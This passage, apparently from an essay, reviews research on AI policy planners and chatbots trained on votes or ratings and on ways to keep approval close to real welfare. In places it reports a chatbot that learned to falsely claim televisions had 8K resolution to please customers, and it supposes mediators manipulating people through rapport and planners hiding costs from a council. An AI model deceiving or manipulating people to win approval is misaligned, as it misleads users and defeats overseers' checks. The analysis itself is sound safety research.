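Σ Cᵢ − (1/(N − 1)) × Σ |Cᵢ − Cⱼ|,

where the second sum covers every pair of workers. Without the tax, this is 100 − 100/3. In a group of four, it amounts to counting each of the poorest worker's coins as 2, the next worker's as 4/3, the next one's as 2/3 and the richest worker's as 0. An extra coin for the richest worker raises productivity, but it lowers equality by just enough to cancel the gain. This is a strong view about fairness, and hard to spot in the phrase "productivity times equality".

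### Gains and tax avoidance

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's tax rates with three alternatives: no taxes, a version of the US federal income tax, and a schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy with a single decision, where the formula's assumptions hold, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates.

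In the more complex economy, the planner scored more than 12 percent higher than the Saez schedule with four workers and 8.6 percent higher with ten, even though the researchers had tuned the Saez schedule to do as well as possible. Part of the planner's advantage came from effects that Saez's formula leaves out. For example, raising a tax that only the most skilled worker paid made that worker buy less wood and stone, which lowered prices and reduced the incomes of the poorest workers. Dal Bó and colleagues found that voters often overlook such indirect effects, so a planner that can simulate them has an advantage over a ballot.

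The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax, though they had no way to hide income. Suppose the rate is 50 percent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20 percent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays only 70. High earners in the simulation learned to shift income between years like this. The AI planner lost more revenue as avoidance increased, but it still collected the most overall and scored highest on the welfare formula.

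The AI Economist's taxes might be unpopular with voters. Tacchetti and colleagues, one of whom also worked on it, note that its marginal rates exceeded 50 percent at every income and reached about 80 percent for low earners. They say these rates are unlikely to be "politically palatable". Zheng and colleagues describe a more uneven schedule in one four-worker economy, with the highest rates on middle incomes and the lowest in the brackets on either side, so the pattern probably varies between scenarios.

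High marginal tax rates on low earners do not necessarily make them poorer, because the planner divides the revenue equally among all workers. A worker who earns 10 coins, pays 8 in tax and receives 30 as their share of the revenue ends up with 32. But that worker would keep only about 2 of the next 10 coins they earned, which many people would find unfair or demoralising. This reaction affects the formula's result only if it changes how much the simulated workers earn.

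### A trial with people

An earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), tested one of the planner's tax schedules on people recruited online, who played in groups of four for real money. The researchers switched off trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. They also lowered the income brackets to a third of their original level, since people produced less than the simulated workers.

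The AI schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule on productivity times equality, and significantly better than no taxes. It significantly outperformed all the alternatives on a different formula, which adds up players' utilities and gives more weight to poorer players. But the researchers report the two results for different batches of games, and they excluded 14 of the 125 games because total production was very low. Tacchetti and colleagues call the results "somewhat equivocal".

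People also behaved in ways the simulated workers did not, such as blocking one another's access to wood and stone. In the investment game, the planner trained on rational players similarly misjudged how real head players would react. A correct definition of welfare would not prevent such mistakes, because the planner also needs an accurate model of how people will respond.

### Sustaining a common resource

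In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner using a welfare formula and more realistic simulated players. These simulated players imitated real ones, as in the original DeepMind study, but the planner maximised the total that players kept over the whole game rather than votes.

The game starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round the planner gives some of the pool to four players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, but the pool can never exceed 200 units. To keep the pool from shrinking, the group has to return about 71 percent of what it receives (1/1.4). If the pool runs out, the game ends.

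Sharing the pool equally let people keep everything they received while others maintained the pool, and only 5 percent of those games lasted all 40 rounds. Sharing it in proportion to what players had last returned kept 60 percent of games going, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. With the AI planner, 65 percent of games lasted, more than half of them with all four players. People kept about 150 percent more in total than under the proportional rule, and the amounts they kept were more equal. The planner typically cut off players who returned too little for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

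The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the planner. It gives player i

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player i's share of the last round's returns),

where R is the size of the pool and w = (R/200)²². When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190 units w is about a third, and at 180 it is only 0.1, so the rule rewards contributors until the pool has nearly recovered.

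In a later experiment with 80 groups under each scheme, players earned more under a retrained planner than under the simple rule. But players under the simple rule judged it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were keener to play under it again. The simple rule also produced less inequality, which was not part of the planner's objective. A designer who looked only at total earnings would have chosen the planner and might not have learned what players disliked about it.

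The ratings should also be read with caution. The researchers explained to players how the simple rule worked, but told those under the planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, so part of the difference in ratings may come from the explanation rather than the rule. Each player also rated only the scheme they had played under, so nobody compared the two directly. Even so, the experiment shows a useful way to combine a formula with approval. Optimising the formula produced a scheme that kept the resource going, and the ratings indicated qualities the formula had left out.

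### Elections among simulated workers

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), both the planner and the workers are language models. Each worker has a skill level and a short biography based on US census data. One, for example, is an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers choose how many hours to work, and the planner adjusts tax rates to raise the sum of their utilities, each weighted by 1 divided by the worker's income.

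One version adds something like approval to the formula by reducing the utility of workers who are not satisfied with the taxes. In this version, the planner's schedule scored 93 percent higher than the US one, while the researchers' Saez benchmark scored 114 percent higher than the US one. The researchers found that benchmark by adjusting the planner's own solution step by step. The paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez, but the benchmark scored higher in both comparisons the paper reports.

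In another version, workers elect a planner every year after reading the candidates' tax plans. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a good plan won and drifted when a poor one did. Karten and colleagues argue that this experimentation can do better than a fixed tax when people want different things.

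These were single runs with a small language model, so they are weak evidence about real elections. They still illustrate what can happen when designers measure welfare but let votes choose the policy. The welfare figures, unlike the vote counts, showed how the majority treated the third worker. Measuring welfare could not prevent that treatment, because the two winners did not need the third worker's vote.

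### What the formulas leave out

Productivity times equality does not count leisure. Suppose four workers each earn 100 coins for 40 hours of work under one tax, and 110 coins for 60 hours under another. Equality is perfect under both, so the score rises from 400 to 440 under the second tax, even though any worker who would rather have 20 free hours than 10 extra coins is worse off. The simulated workers' own utility includes labour, so in this respect it was closer to their welfare than the planner's objective was.

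The formula also leaves out security, because both its parts depend on the coins workers have accumulated. A worker who earns 10 coins every year for ten years finishes with the same amount as one who earns nothing for nine years and 100 coins in the tenth, but the second may have spent nine years in poverty.

The definition covers fairness only partly, because its equality term does not distinguish a worker who earns little for lack of skill from one who prefers not to work. Voters in the investment game cared about a similar difference when they favoured schemes that penalised free riders.

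Designers can add terms for all of these, but each new term needs a weight. Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on the weighted sum of utilities, which does include labour. The Saez schedule always beat the US one on that measure, but the US schedule often won on productivity times equality, especially with ten workers. Designers therefore have to choose a definition of welfare before they can say which of the two taxes is better. If they leave something out or weight it wrongly, the planner may sacrifice it, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts.

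### When approval is the target

Suppose a planner recommends the tax in the table above, and the workers understand exactly what it would do and reject it by three votes to one. On a preference account of welfare, each worker's informed approval comes close to being welfare itself, and the coin formula is a proxy for it.

This argument applies best to one person making a choice about their own life. In a group, someone still has to weigh the three workers' losses against the fourth's gain. People also approve of things for reasons other than their own welfare. One of the richer workers might vote for the tax because it seems fair, despite expecting to be worse off. A planner that treated this vote as evidence that the tax benefits the worker would be wrong, even if the worker was well informed.

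### The authority of a vote

There is also a democratic argument for following the vote, which does not depend on any account of welfare. Suppose a town votes to cut taxes instead of repairing its levee, and a planner correctly calculates that the repair would do residents more good. Repairing the levee anyway would make the town safer but take away its residents' power to decide. On this view, a vote gives each person an equal say in rules that everyone must live under, which is a reason to respect the result even when the majority has chosen badly. Overruling residents for their own good treats them as unfit to run their own affairs, which critics call paternalism.

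Under this objection, the planner could still advise residents by publishing its calculation, and they could vote again. The objection also does not protect every majority decision. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them, but he accepted coercion to prevent harm to others. In the shared fund where three people outvoted two, a rule protecting the two would not be paternalistic, because it would shield them from other people's choices rather than their own.

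The democratic argument also depends on whether people have actually voted. The original DeepMind planner trained only on predicted votes. These predictions may be good evidence of what people would choose, but people don't exercise authority by having their data in a training set. The argument therefore supports letting people accept or reject a planner's proposals much more than it supports training the planner to maximise predicted approval and then implementing the result.

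### Is majority preference democracy?

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh object to DeepMind calling its method "Democratic AI". They describe the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. They argue that democracy is more than finding the policy a majority prefers, and draw on several political theorists to explain what the method lacks.

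Joseph Schumpeter argued that voters choose leaders, and that competition for office gives them a reason to govern well. Robert Dahl stressed the organisations through which different groups make themselves heard. Theorists of deliberative democracy, following Jürgen Habermas, want people to exchange arguments and perhaps change their minds before they decide. A planner that adds up existing preferences leaves out this exchange. Chantal Mouffe, by contrast, thinks that some conflicts should stay unresolved, and that emotion and identity have a legitimate part in politics.

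These theories disagree with one another, and few real elections would satisfy all of them. The criticism still weakens the democratic case for approval-trained planners, because much of a vote's authority may come from the debate, the opposition and the chance to replace a government. The AI Economist's researchers suggest that publishing their code could democratise policymaking. Sætra and colleagues call this idea hollow without some link to public deliberation, and fear that companies with the data and computing power would end up in control.

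The researchers concede much of this. The DeepMind team wrote in its original study that it was not proposing an "AI government" that makes policy without human involvement. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues hope that machine learning will inform policymakers, not replace them. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that learning from votes captures "only a limited version of democracy", and do not think AI-designed mechanisms are ready for real use. The two sides disagree less about what to do now than their argument over the name suggests.

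### Preferences as information

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the preference account more directly, arguing that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so an AI system should treat preferences as information about those values and not as its target. Aiming for informed preferences helps when people have made a mistake or have not thought something through, but not when their values change, as in the town that lost interest in its theatre.

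Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish what people say when a developer asks them from what would be good for them and from what they think best overall. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may show what users would enjoy, but not whether the chatbot should generate the stories. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, either because respect for other people requires it or because everyone would favour such a policy on reflection.

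They would not support building one powerful planner to satisfy everyone's preferences, even if those preferences were perfectly known. They argue that planning for a whole society is too complex to compute, and that no developer has an incentive to serve everyone impartially. Such a planner would also concentrate enormous power, probably in the hands of people who would impose their own values. These objections apply equally to a single planner that uses a welfare formula.

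Their alternative is to have many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A good assistant, for instance, would help someone with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and would refuse to harm others. They accept that maximising a score can be reasonable for a system with a narrow task, so their argument is weak against a planner that only divides a fund in a game. Approval also remains important under their alternative, because people have to agree on the standards.

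### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the dispute between people who prefer votes and people who prefer formulas is about facts. They may disagree about whether voters' understanding of their own lives is a better guide than any formula, or whether voters miss too much. Experiments can help by testing whether people still approve of a rule after living with its results.

They cannot settle what welfare is. Suppose the workers who rejected the tax keep rejecting it after years of experience, even though they would be healthier and less anxious with it. A preference theorist could conclude that the tax was bad for them, while an objective-list theorist could conclude that they were wrong about what is good for them.

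Two people who agree that the workers were mistaken may still disagree about what the planner should do. One may think it should impose the tax because the tax would make the workers better off. The other may think that the decision belongs to the workers and that no improvement in the planner's measure of welfare would change this.

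## Ways of keeping approval close to welfare

Designers who use approval to guide a planner can bring approval closer to welfare by helping people judge better, counting votes differently, limiting how hard the planner optimises, or checking its results against something they did not use to train it. Each remedy addresses one cause of divergence and usually leaves the others in place.

### Asking again later

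People often rate an answer or a rule before they know its effects. The simplest remedy is to ask them later, but the delay may have to be long. In the shared fund with a 1 in 20 chance each month of losing 50 coins, the scheme without the safeguard won 19 monthly votes out of 20. If people instead vote once a year for whichever scheme paid out more that year, the scheme without the safeguard still wins 54 percent of votes (0.95¹²). If they vote every two years, it wins 29 percent.

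Training on such votes would be very slow. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising chatbots for users' well-being, notes that long-run outcomes are hard to turn into the frequent signals that training needs. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the wait by simulating the consequences. They trained small chatbots to advise customers played by a larger language model, which also simulated how the purchases turned out. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. In one version of the training, the customer rated the advice immediately. In the other, the customer first learned the outcome of the purchase, for example whether the television had the required resolution.

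The researchers also calculated each customer's true utility. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who spent £500 when a suitable product was available for as little as £400 scored 0.8. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

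The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way and rate the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Participants could also return the product, and the researchers used returns as a measure of regret.

| Ratings used in training | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Later rating (out of 5) | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
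| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who compared the two chatbots on those alone would have missed the difference.

The simulator predicts the outcome of a purchase without seeing what the chatbot said about it, so the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by raising the customer's hopes. It could still learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates. In the trial, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot trained on such ratings might not be marked down for talking customers out of good purchases. Shopping is also an easy case, because one fact can show whether the purchase was a mistake. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

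In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected delayed ratings of everyday chatbot conversations, though they did not train a chatbot on them. Their browser extension prompted people to rate a conversation after it ended, and again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks it captured 182 conversations by eight people, who gave follow-up ratings for 71 of them. When trust changed, it usually fell, and people attributed the changes more to checking other sources or seeing results than to the passage of time. The sample is far too small to show how common such changes are. Delayed ratings are also hard to collect, since most conversations received none and the extension had to monitor people's browsing and email to detect related events.

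Delaying the rating does not help when the chatbot has left the user with a lasting false belief or a new taste, because the later rating will reflect that belief or taste.

### Informing voters and letting them deliberate

Some decisions leave no time for a trial. A town that must decide now whether to rebuild its levee can only inform residents before they vote. Citizens' assemblies hear from experts, and deliberative polls give participants balanced briefing materials, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* This can alert voters to effects they would otherwise overlook, but it fails if whoever writes the briefing wants a particular result, so a planner that benefits from winning the vote should not write it. Tessler and colleagues think AI could act as an expert on call, but warn that a system that builds rapport with people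 one to one could manipulate them.

Deliberation also asks people to consider one another's reasons, but it takes time. Public consultations on how the United States allocates donated kidneys took 20 years to produce a widely praised new formula.

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to make deliberation faster. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows people the top-ranked statements. The participants rank these and criticise the winner, the system revises it, and they vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes.

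In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people. Participants rated its statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, and preferred them in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after discussions mediated by the AI, but not after discussions without a mediator. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the UK. The AI's first statements gave minority views weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, and its revised statements gave those views more weight.

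People can agree more without being better informed. The researchers trained the system on participants' rankings and quality ratings, so its statements are also optimised for approval. The original design did not assess whether participants' opinions were well founded. If all five participants wrongly believe that a levee is safe, the system may help them state that belief clearly.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reach their own views. In Volpe's reading, Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus.

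Tessler and colleagues add that in much larger groups, a system that maximises endorsement might produce bland statements with little content. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages so that people can inspect the statement at every level. Nobody has shown that this works at that scale.

Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The study did not show them what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds. If it doesn't, the people who take part in these deliberations will be those who already trust AI, and their agreement will be weaker evidence about everyone else.

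### Counting strength of preference

A voting rule that registers how strongly people prefer each option might protect a minority from a majority that knowingly harms it. Better information does not help in this case, because the majority already understands the effects of its vote.

One such rule is quadratic voting, in which a voter spends n² credits to cast n votes, so the next vote takes about 2n more. If each vote raises the chance of getting one's way by p, a voter with s credits at stake gains p × s from it on average, and should stop buying votes when 2n = p × s. The number of votes is then proportional to the stake. In the first shared-fund example, the three people who gained 4 coins each would together cast votes in proportion to 3 × 4 = 12, and the two who lost 16 each in proportion to 2 × 16 = 32, so the equal rule would win.

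This calculation assumes that people know their stakes and do not coordinate. Two friends who each cast five votes spend 50 credits in total, while one person casting ten votes spends 100, so groups can gain by spreading their votes. If the credits are money, rich people can also buy more influence. Giving everybody the same number of credits to spend over many decisions avoids this, but someone who cares strongly about everything then has no more influence than someone who cares mildly about everything.

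Asking people how strongly they feel is worse, because they can exaggerate without penalty. Tessler and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier version of the Habermas Machine, which weighed people's strength of preference directly instead of combining rankings. Similarly, Tacchetti and colleagues point out that when a planner is trained on votes, participants who know their behaviour will train it may act differently to influence the result.

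### Hard limits that protect minorities

Koster and colleagues suggested adding protections for minorities to their planner's objective, but did not test any. Designers could use a penalty or a hard limit. With a penalty, the planner could still choose a scheme that harms a minority if it won enough extra votes, whereas a hard limit would rule that scheme out however popular it was.

The investment game with three rich players and one poor one shows how much the choice of limit matters. The rich players have 10 coins each and the poor player has 2. They all contribute all their coins, so the fund grows to 51.2 coins.

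| Limit | Each rich player's return | Poor player's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.07 | 0 |
| Nobody gets back less than they contributed | 16.4 | 2 |
| Nobody gets back less than 1.6 times what they contributed | 16 | 3.2 |

Even with a limit on how far the poor player can fall, a planner that serves the majority pushes that player down to the limit. The limit also protects only what designers can specify in advance. A guaranteed minimum number of coins would not stop a planner that also controlled housing from giving the poor player a worse place to live. But if every group can veto any loss, the planner may be unable to change anything, including an unfair starting point.

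Limits also don't protect people whom the designers forgot to include. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest addressing this by choosing participants carefully or selecting representatives by lot. A lottery gives members of a small group a fair chance of taking part, though it may select none of them.

### Voting on goals

Voters may know what they want from a tax without knowing which tax would achieve it. In *Position*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose Social Environment Design, a framework in which people vote on the objective and an AI planner finds the means. This remedies votes that go wrong because people misjudge how a rule will work.

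The process is a loop. People first report their preferences among measures of welfare, and a voting rule turns these into an objective. The planner then chooses rules to maximise that objective. People live under the rules for a while, each pursuing their own interests, and the situation at the end becomes the starting point for the next vote. In symbols, the planner solves

maximise w(φ, π) subject to D(φ₀, φ) ≤ δ,

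where w is the chosen objective, φ is the planner's rules and π is how people behave under them. D measures how far the rules depart from an initial policy φ₀, and δ is the largest departure allowed.

The table below applies three of their suggested objectives to the schemes compared earlier for endowments of [10, 2, 2, 2]. In that comparison, M2 beat the libertarian scheme by three votes to one, although M1 was better for everybody.

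| Objective | Libertarian | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 25.6 | 22.6 | 20.2 |
| Lowest return | 3.2 | 4 | 3.73 |
| Geometric mean of returns | 4.79 | 5.10 | 4.65 |

None of these objectives would lead the planner to choose M2. If players care most about the total, the planner chooses the libertarian scheme, and the other two objectives favour M1. But the tail players can still choose the objective that pays them best, so voting on goals does not by itself prevent a majority from serving its own interests. Zhang and colleagues do not specify the voting rule, so it could give minorities more weight. They also leave open whether people would have reason to report their preferences truthfully. Their framework allows the voting rule to count the designer's preferences, so a designer could use it to override everyone else.

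They illustrate the framework with a game in which simulated players pick apples. If players strip an area bare, its apples never grow back. The planner taxes the apples at three rates, shares the revenue equally and maximises

η × total apples + (1 − η) × the smallest number collected by any player.

The researchers assign each player a random level of selfishness, and the weight η is the average of these levels. So nobody votes in this example, and it does not use the limit on departures from the initial policy. The paper releases the code but reports no experimental results.

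The planner also has a short time horizon. It maximises the current round's objective, which the next vote may change, so it has little reason to leave apples for later rounds. Zhang and colleagues leave longer-term objectives to future work and list many other open problems, including how to model real people and whether the process stabilises. Their proposed division of labour is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it produces better rules than voting on the rules themselves.

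### Penalties and early stopping

Weaker optimisation addresses errors that are harmless for ordinary options but serious for extreme ones. Chatbot developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score in proportion to the KL divergence from the original model. Aouad and colleagues give the formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

original probability × exp(β × score),

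where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose β is 1 and the original model gives a certain answer 1 percent of the time. If this answer scores 2 points more than all the others, its probability rises to about 7 percent. If it scores 10 points more, its probability rises above 99 percent. The penalty therefore restrains the model when errors in the score are moderate, and much less when an answer is wildly overrated.

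Under the logarithmic rule for how much to optimise, a developer who goes from 1,000 comparisons to a million should only about double the permitted divergence.

Another approach is to stop training early. A developer can regularly ask people to rate a fresh sample of answers and stop when their ratings no longer rise. This detects when a reward model's scores have diverged from people's opinions, which is the problem that overoptimisation curves measure. But if the answers are becoming more persuasive instead of better, the ratings may keep rising and training will continue.

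### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a limit that holds no matter how wrong the score is. A quantilizer starts from some ordinary way of choosing actions. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, with the same relative probabilities as before. For example, with q set to 0.01, a town could collect 1,000 tax proposals from residents, use a model of voters to find the ten most popular, and draw one by lot.

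Let γ(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions outside the top fraction have a probability of zero. The actions inside it had a combined probability of q, which must now add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

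Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it is under ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.01, it is at most 100 times as high. If one ordinary proposal in a million would bankrupt the town, the quantilizer picks such a proposal at most once in 10,000 times. A planner that maximises popularity would pick it every time if it were the most popular. Designers do not need to know what the cost is or how to measure it, because the proof works for all costs.

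A limit on KL divergence is a weaker safeguard. The quantilizer's divergence from ordinary behaviour is at most log 100, or about 4.6, but another system with a divergence of 4.6 could choose the one-in-a-million proposal about 38 percent of the time.

The guarantee depends on ordinary behaviour being fairly safe. If one ordinary proposal in 200 is disastrous, the bound allows the quantilizer to pick a disastrous one half the time. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. A harmful plan that takes ten separate steps could become up to 100¹⁰ times more likely if a quantilizer chose each step. Applying the quantilizer once to whole plans avoids this, but then someone has to define an ordinary plan.

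The limit that makes this method safer also makes it miss rare good ideas. The best q depends on the errors in the score. In the earlier comparison, choosing from the top 10 percent of rules worked better than choosing from the top 1 percent when errors were heavy-tailed, and worse when they were normal. The bound on harm held in both cases, but the designer could not use it to choose q.

### Measures kept out of training

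Designers can also track measures of welfare that the planner does not train on. Koster and colleagues did this when they compared the group's total return and the inequality between players. A city could check residents' health or debts a year after introducing a new tax. Such measures can reveal that a planner is winning votes while making people worse off, whatever the cause, as long as the harm affects what is being measured.

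Checks are most informative when they play no part in choosing the rule. In the earlier example, a planner picks the rule with the highest approval out of 1,000. Approval equals welfare plus an error, and welfare and the error each have a variance of 1. We can add a check that also equals welfare plus an error, whose error has the same variance but is independent of everything else.

| The planner selects on | Winner's welfare | Winner's average reading on the check |
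|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Average of approval and the check | 2.6 | 4.0 |

In the first row, the check is right on average because its errors did not affect which rule won. In the second, the planner favours rules that the check happens to overrate, so the check has become another proxy and reads far too high. Training on the check does improve welfare in this example, so designers may have good reason to do it, but they then need a new check to measure how well the planner is doing.

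The same thing happens more slowly if developers never train on a check but reject every version that fails it. After enough attempts, a version may pass by luck or because it has a fault that the check misses. The tests for sycophancy that OpenAI added after withdrawing its GPT-4o update could become less reliable in this way. Developers can slow the process by using a check rarely, replacing it occasionally, or giving it to outsiders who report only whether the system passed.

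### Rules that people can inspect

Inspection can reveal a bad rule before anyone has to live under it. Koster and colleagues gave their planner no memory partly so that anyone could see from a plot of its scheme how it treats free riders. Having no memory also stopped the planner from tracking individual players, which protected their privacy.

Players rated this planner as more transparent and predictable than the one trained on rational players. They also rated it as more transparent than equal sharing, even though equal sharing is about the simplest rule possible. People's impressions of transparency may therefore be a poor substitute for examining the rule.

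The effects of a simple rule can also be hard to foresee, as with the fall in contributions under equal sharing. A simple planner may be less effective too, for instance if it can't distinguish a habitual free rider from someone who had one bad round. Tacchetti and colleagues think there may be a fundamental trade-off between a system's power and its interpretability.

People can also check the predictions of systems that predict votes. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants how the Habermas Machine predicts they will rank statements, so that they can correct any errors. This would be especially useful for people whose dialect or opinions are rare in the training data, because the model is more likely to predict their rankings wrongly.

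### Leaving adoption to people

Koster and colleagues want elected representatives to decide whether to implement what an AI planner designs. Requiring the representatives' approval limits the damage a planner can do and respects people's authority to reject even a good proposal. Representatives can also ask for evidence that the planner never considered.

Representatives can still make bad decisions, because they face the same hidden effects and electoral pressures as before. They may also trust the planner too much or too little. The players in DeepMind's experiment did not know which referee was an AI, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the players might have preferred a human if they had known.

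Requiring a council's consent is a weaker safeguard if the planner learns from which proposals succeed. Suppose a council rejects a tax plan because its costs are easy to see, and the designers use that decision as training data. The next plan may have the same costs in a less visible form, because the planner is now maximising the council's approval too. Designers can leave the council's decisions out of the training data, and the council can adopt new rules that lapse after a trial period unless it votes to renew them. Before that vote, it can compare the planner's predictions with what happened to the people who lived under the rules.
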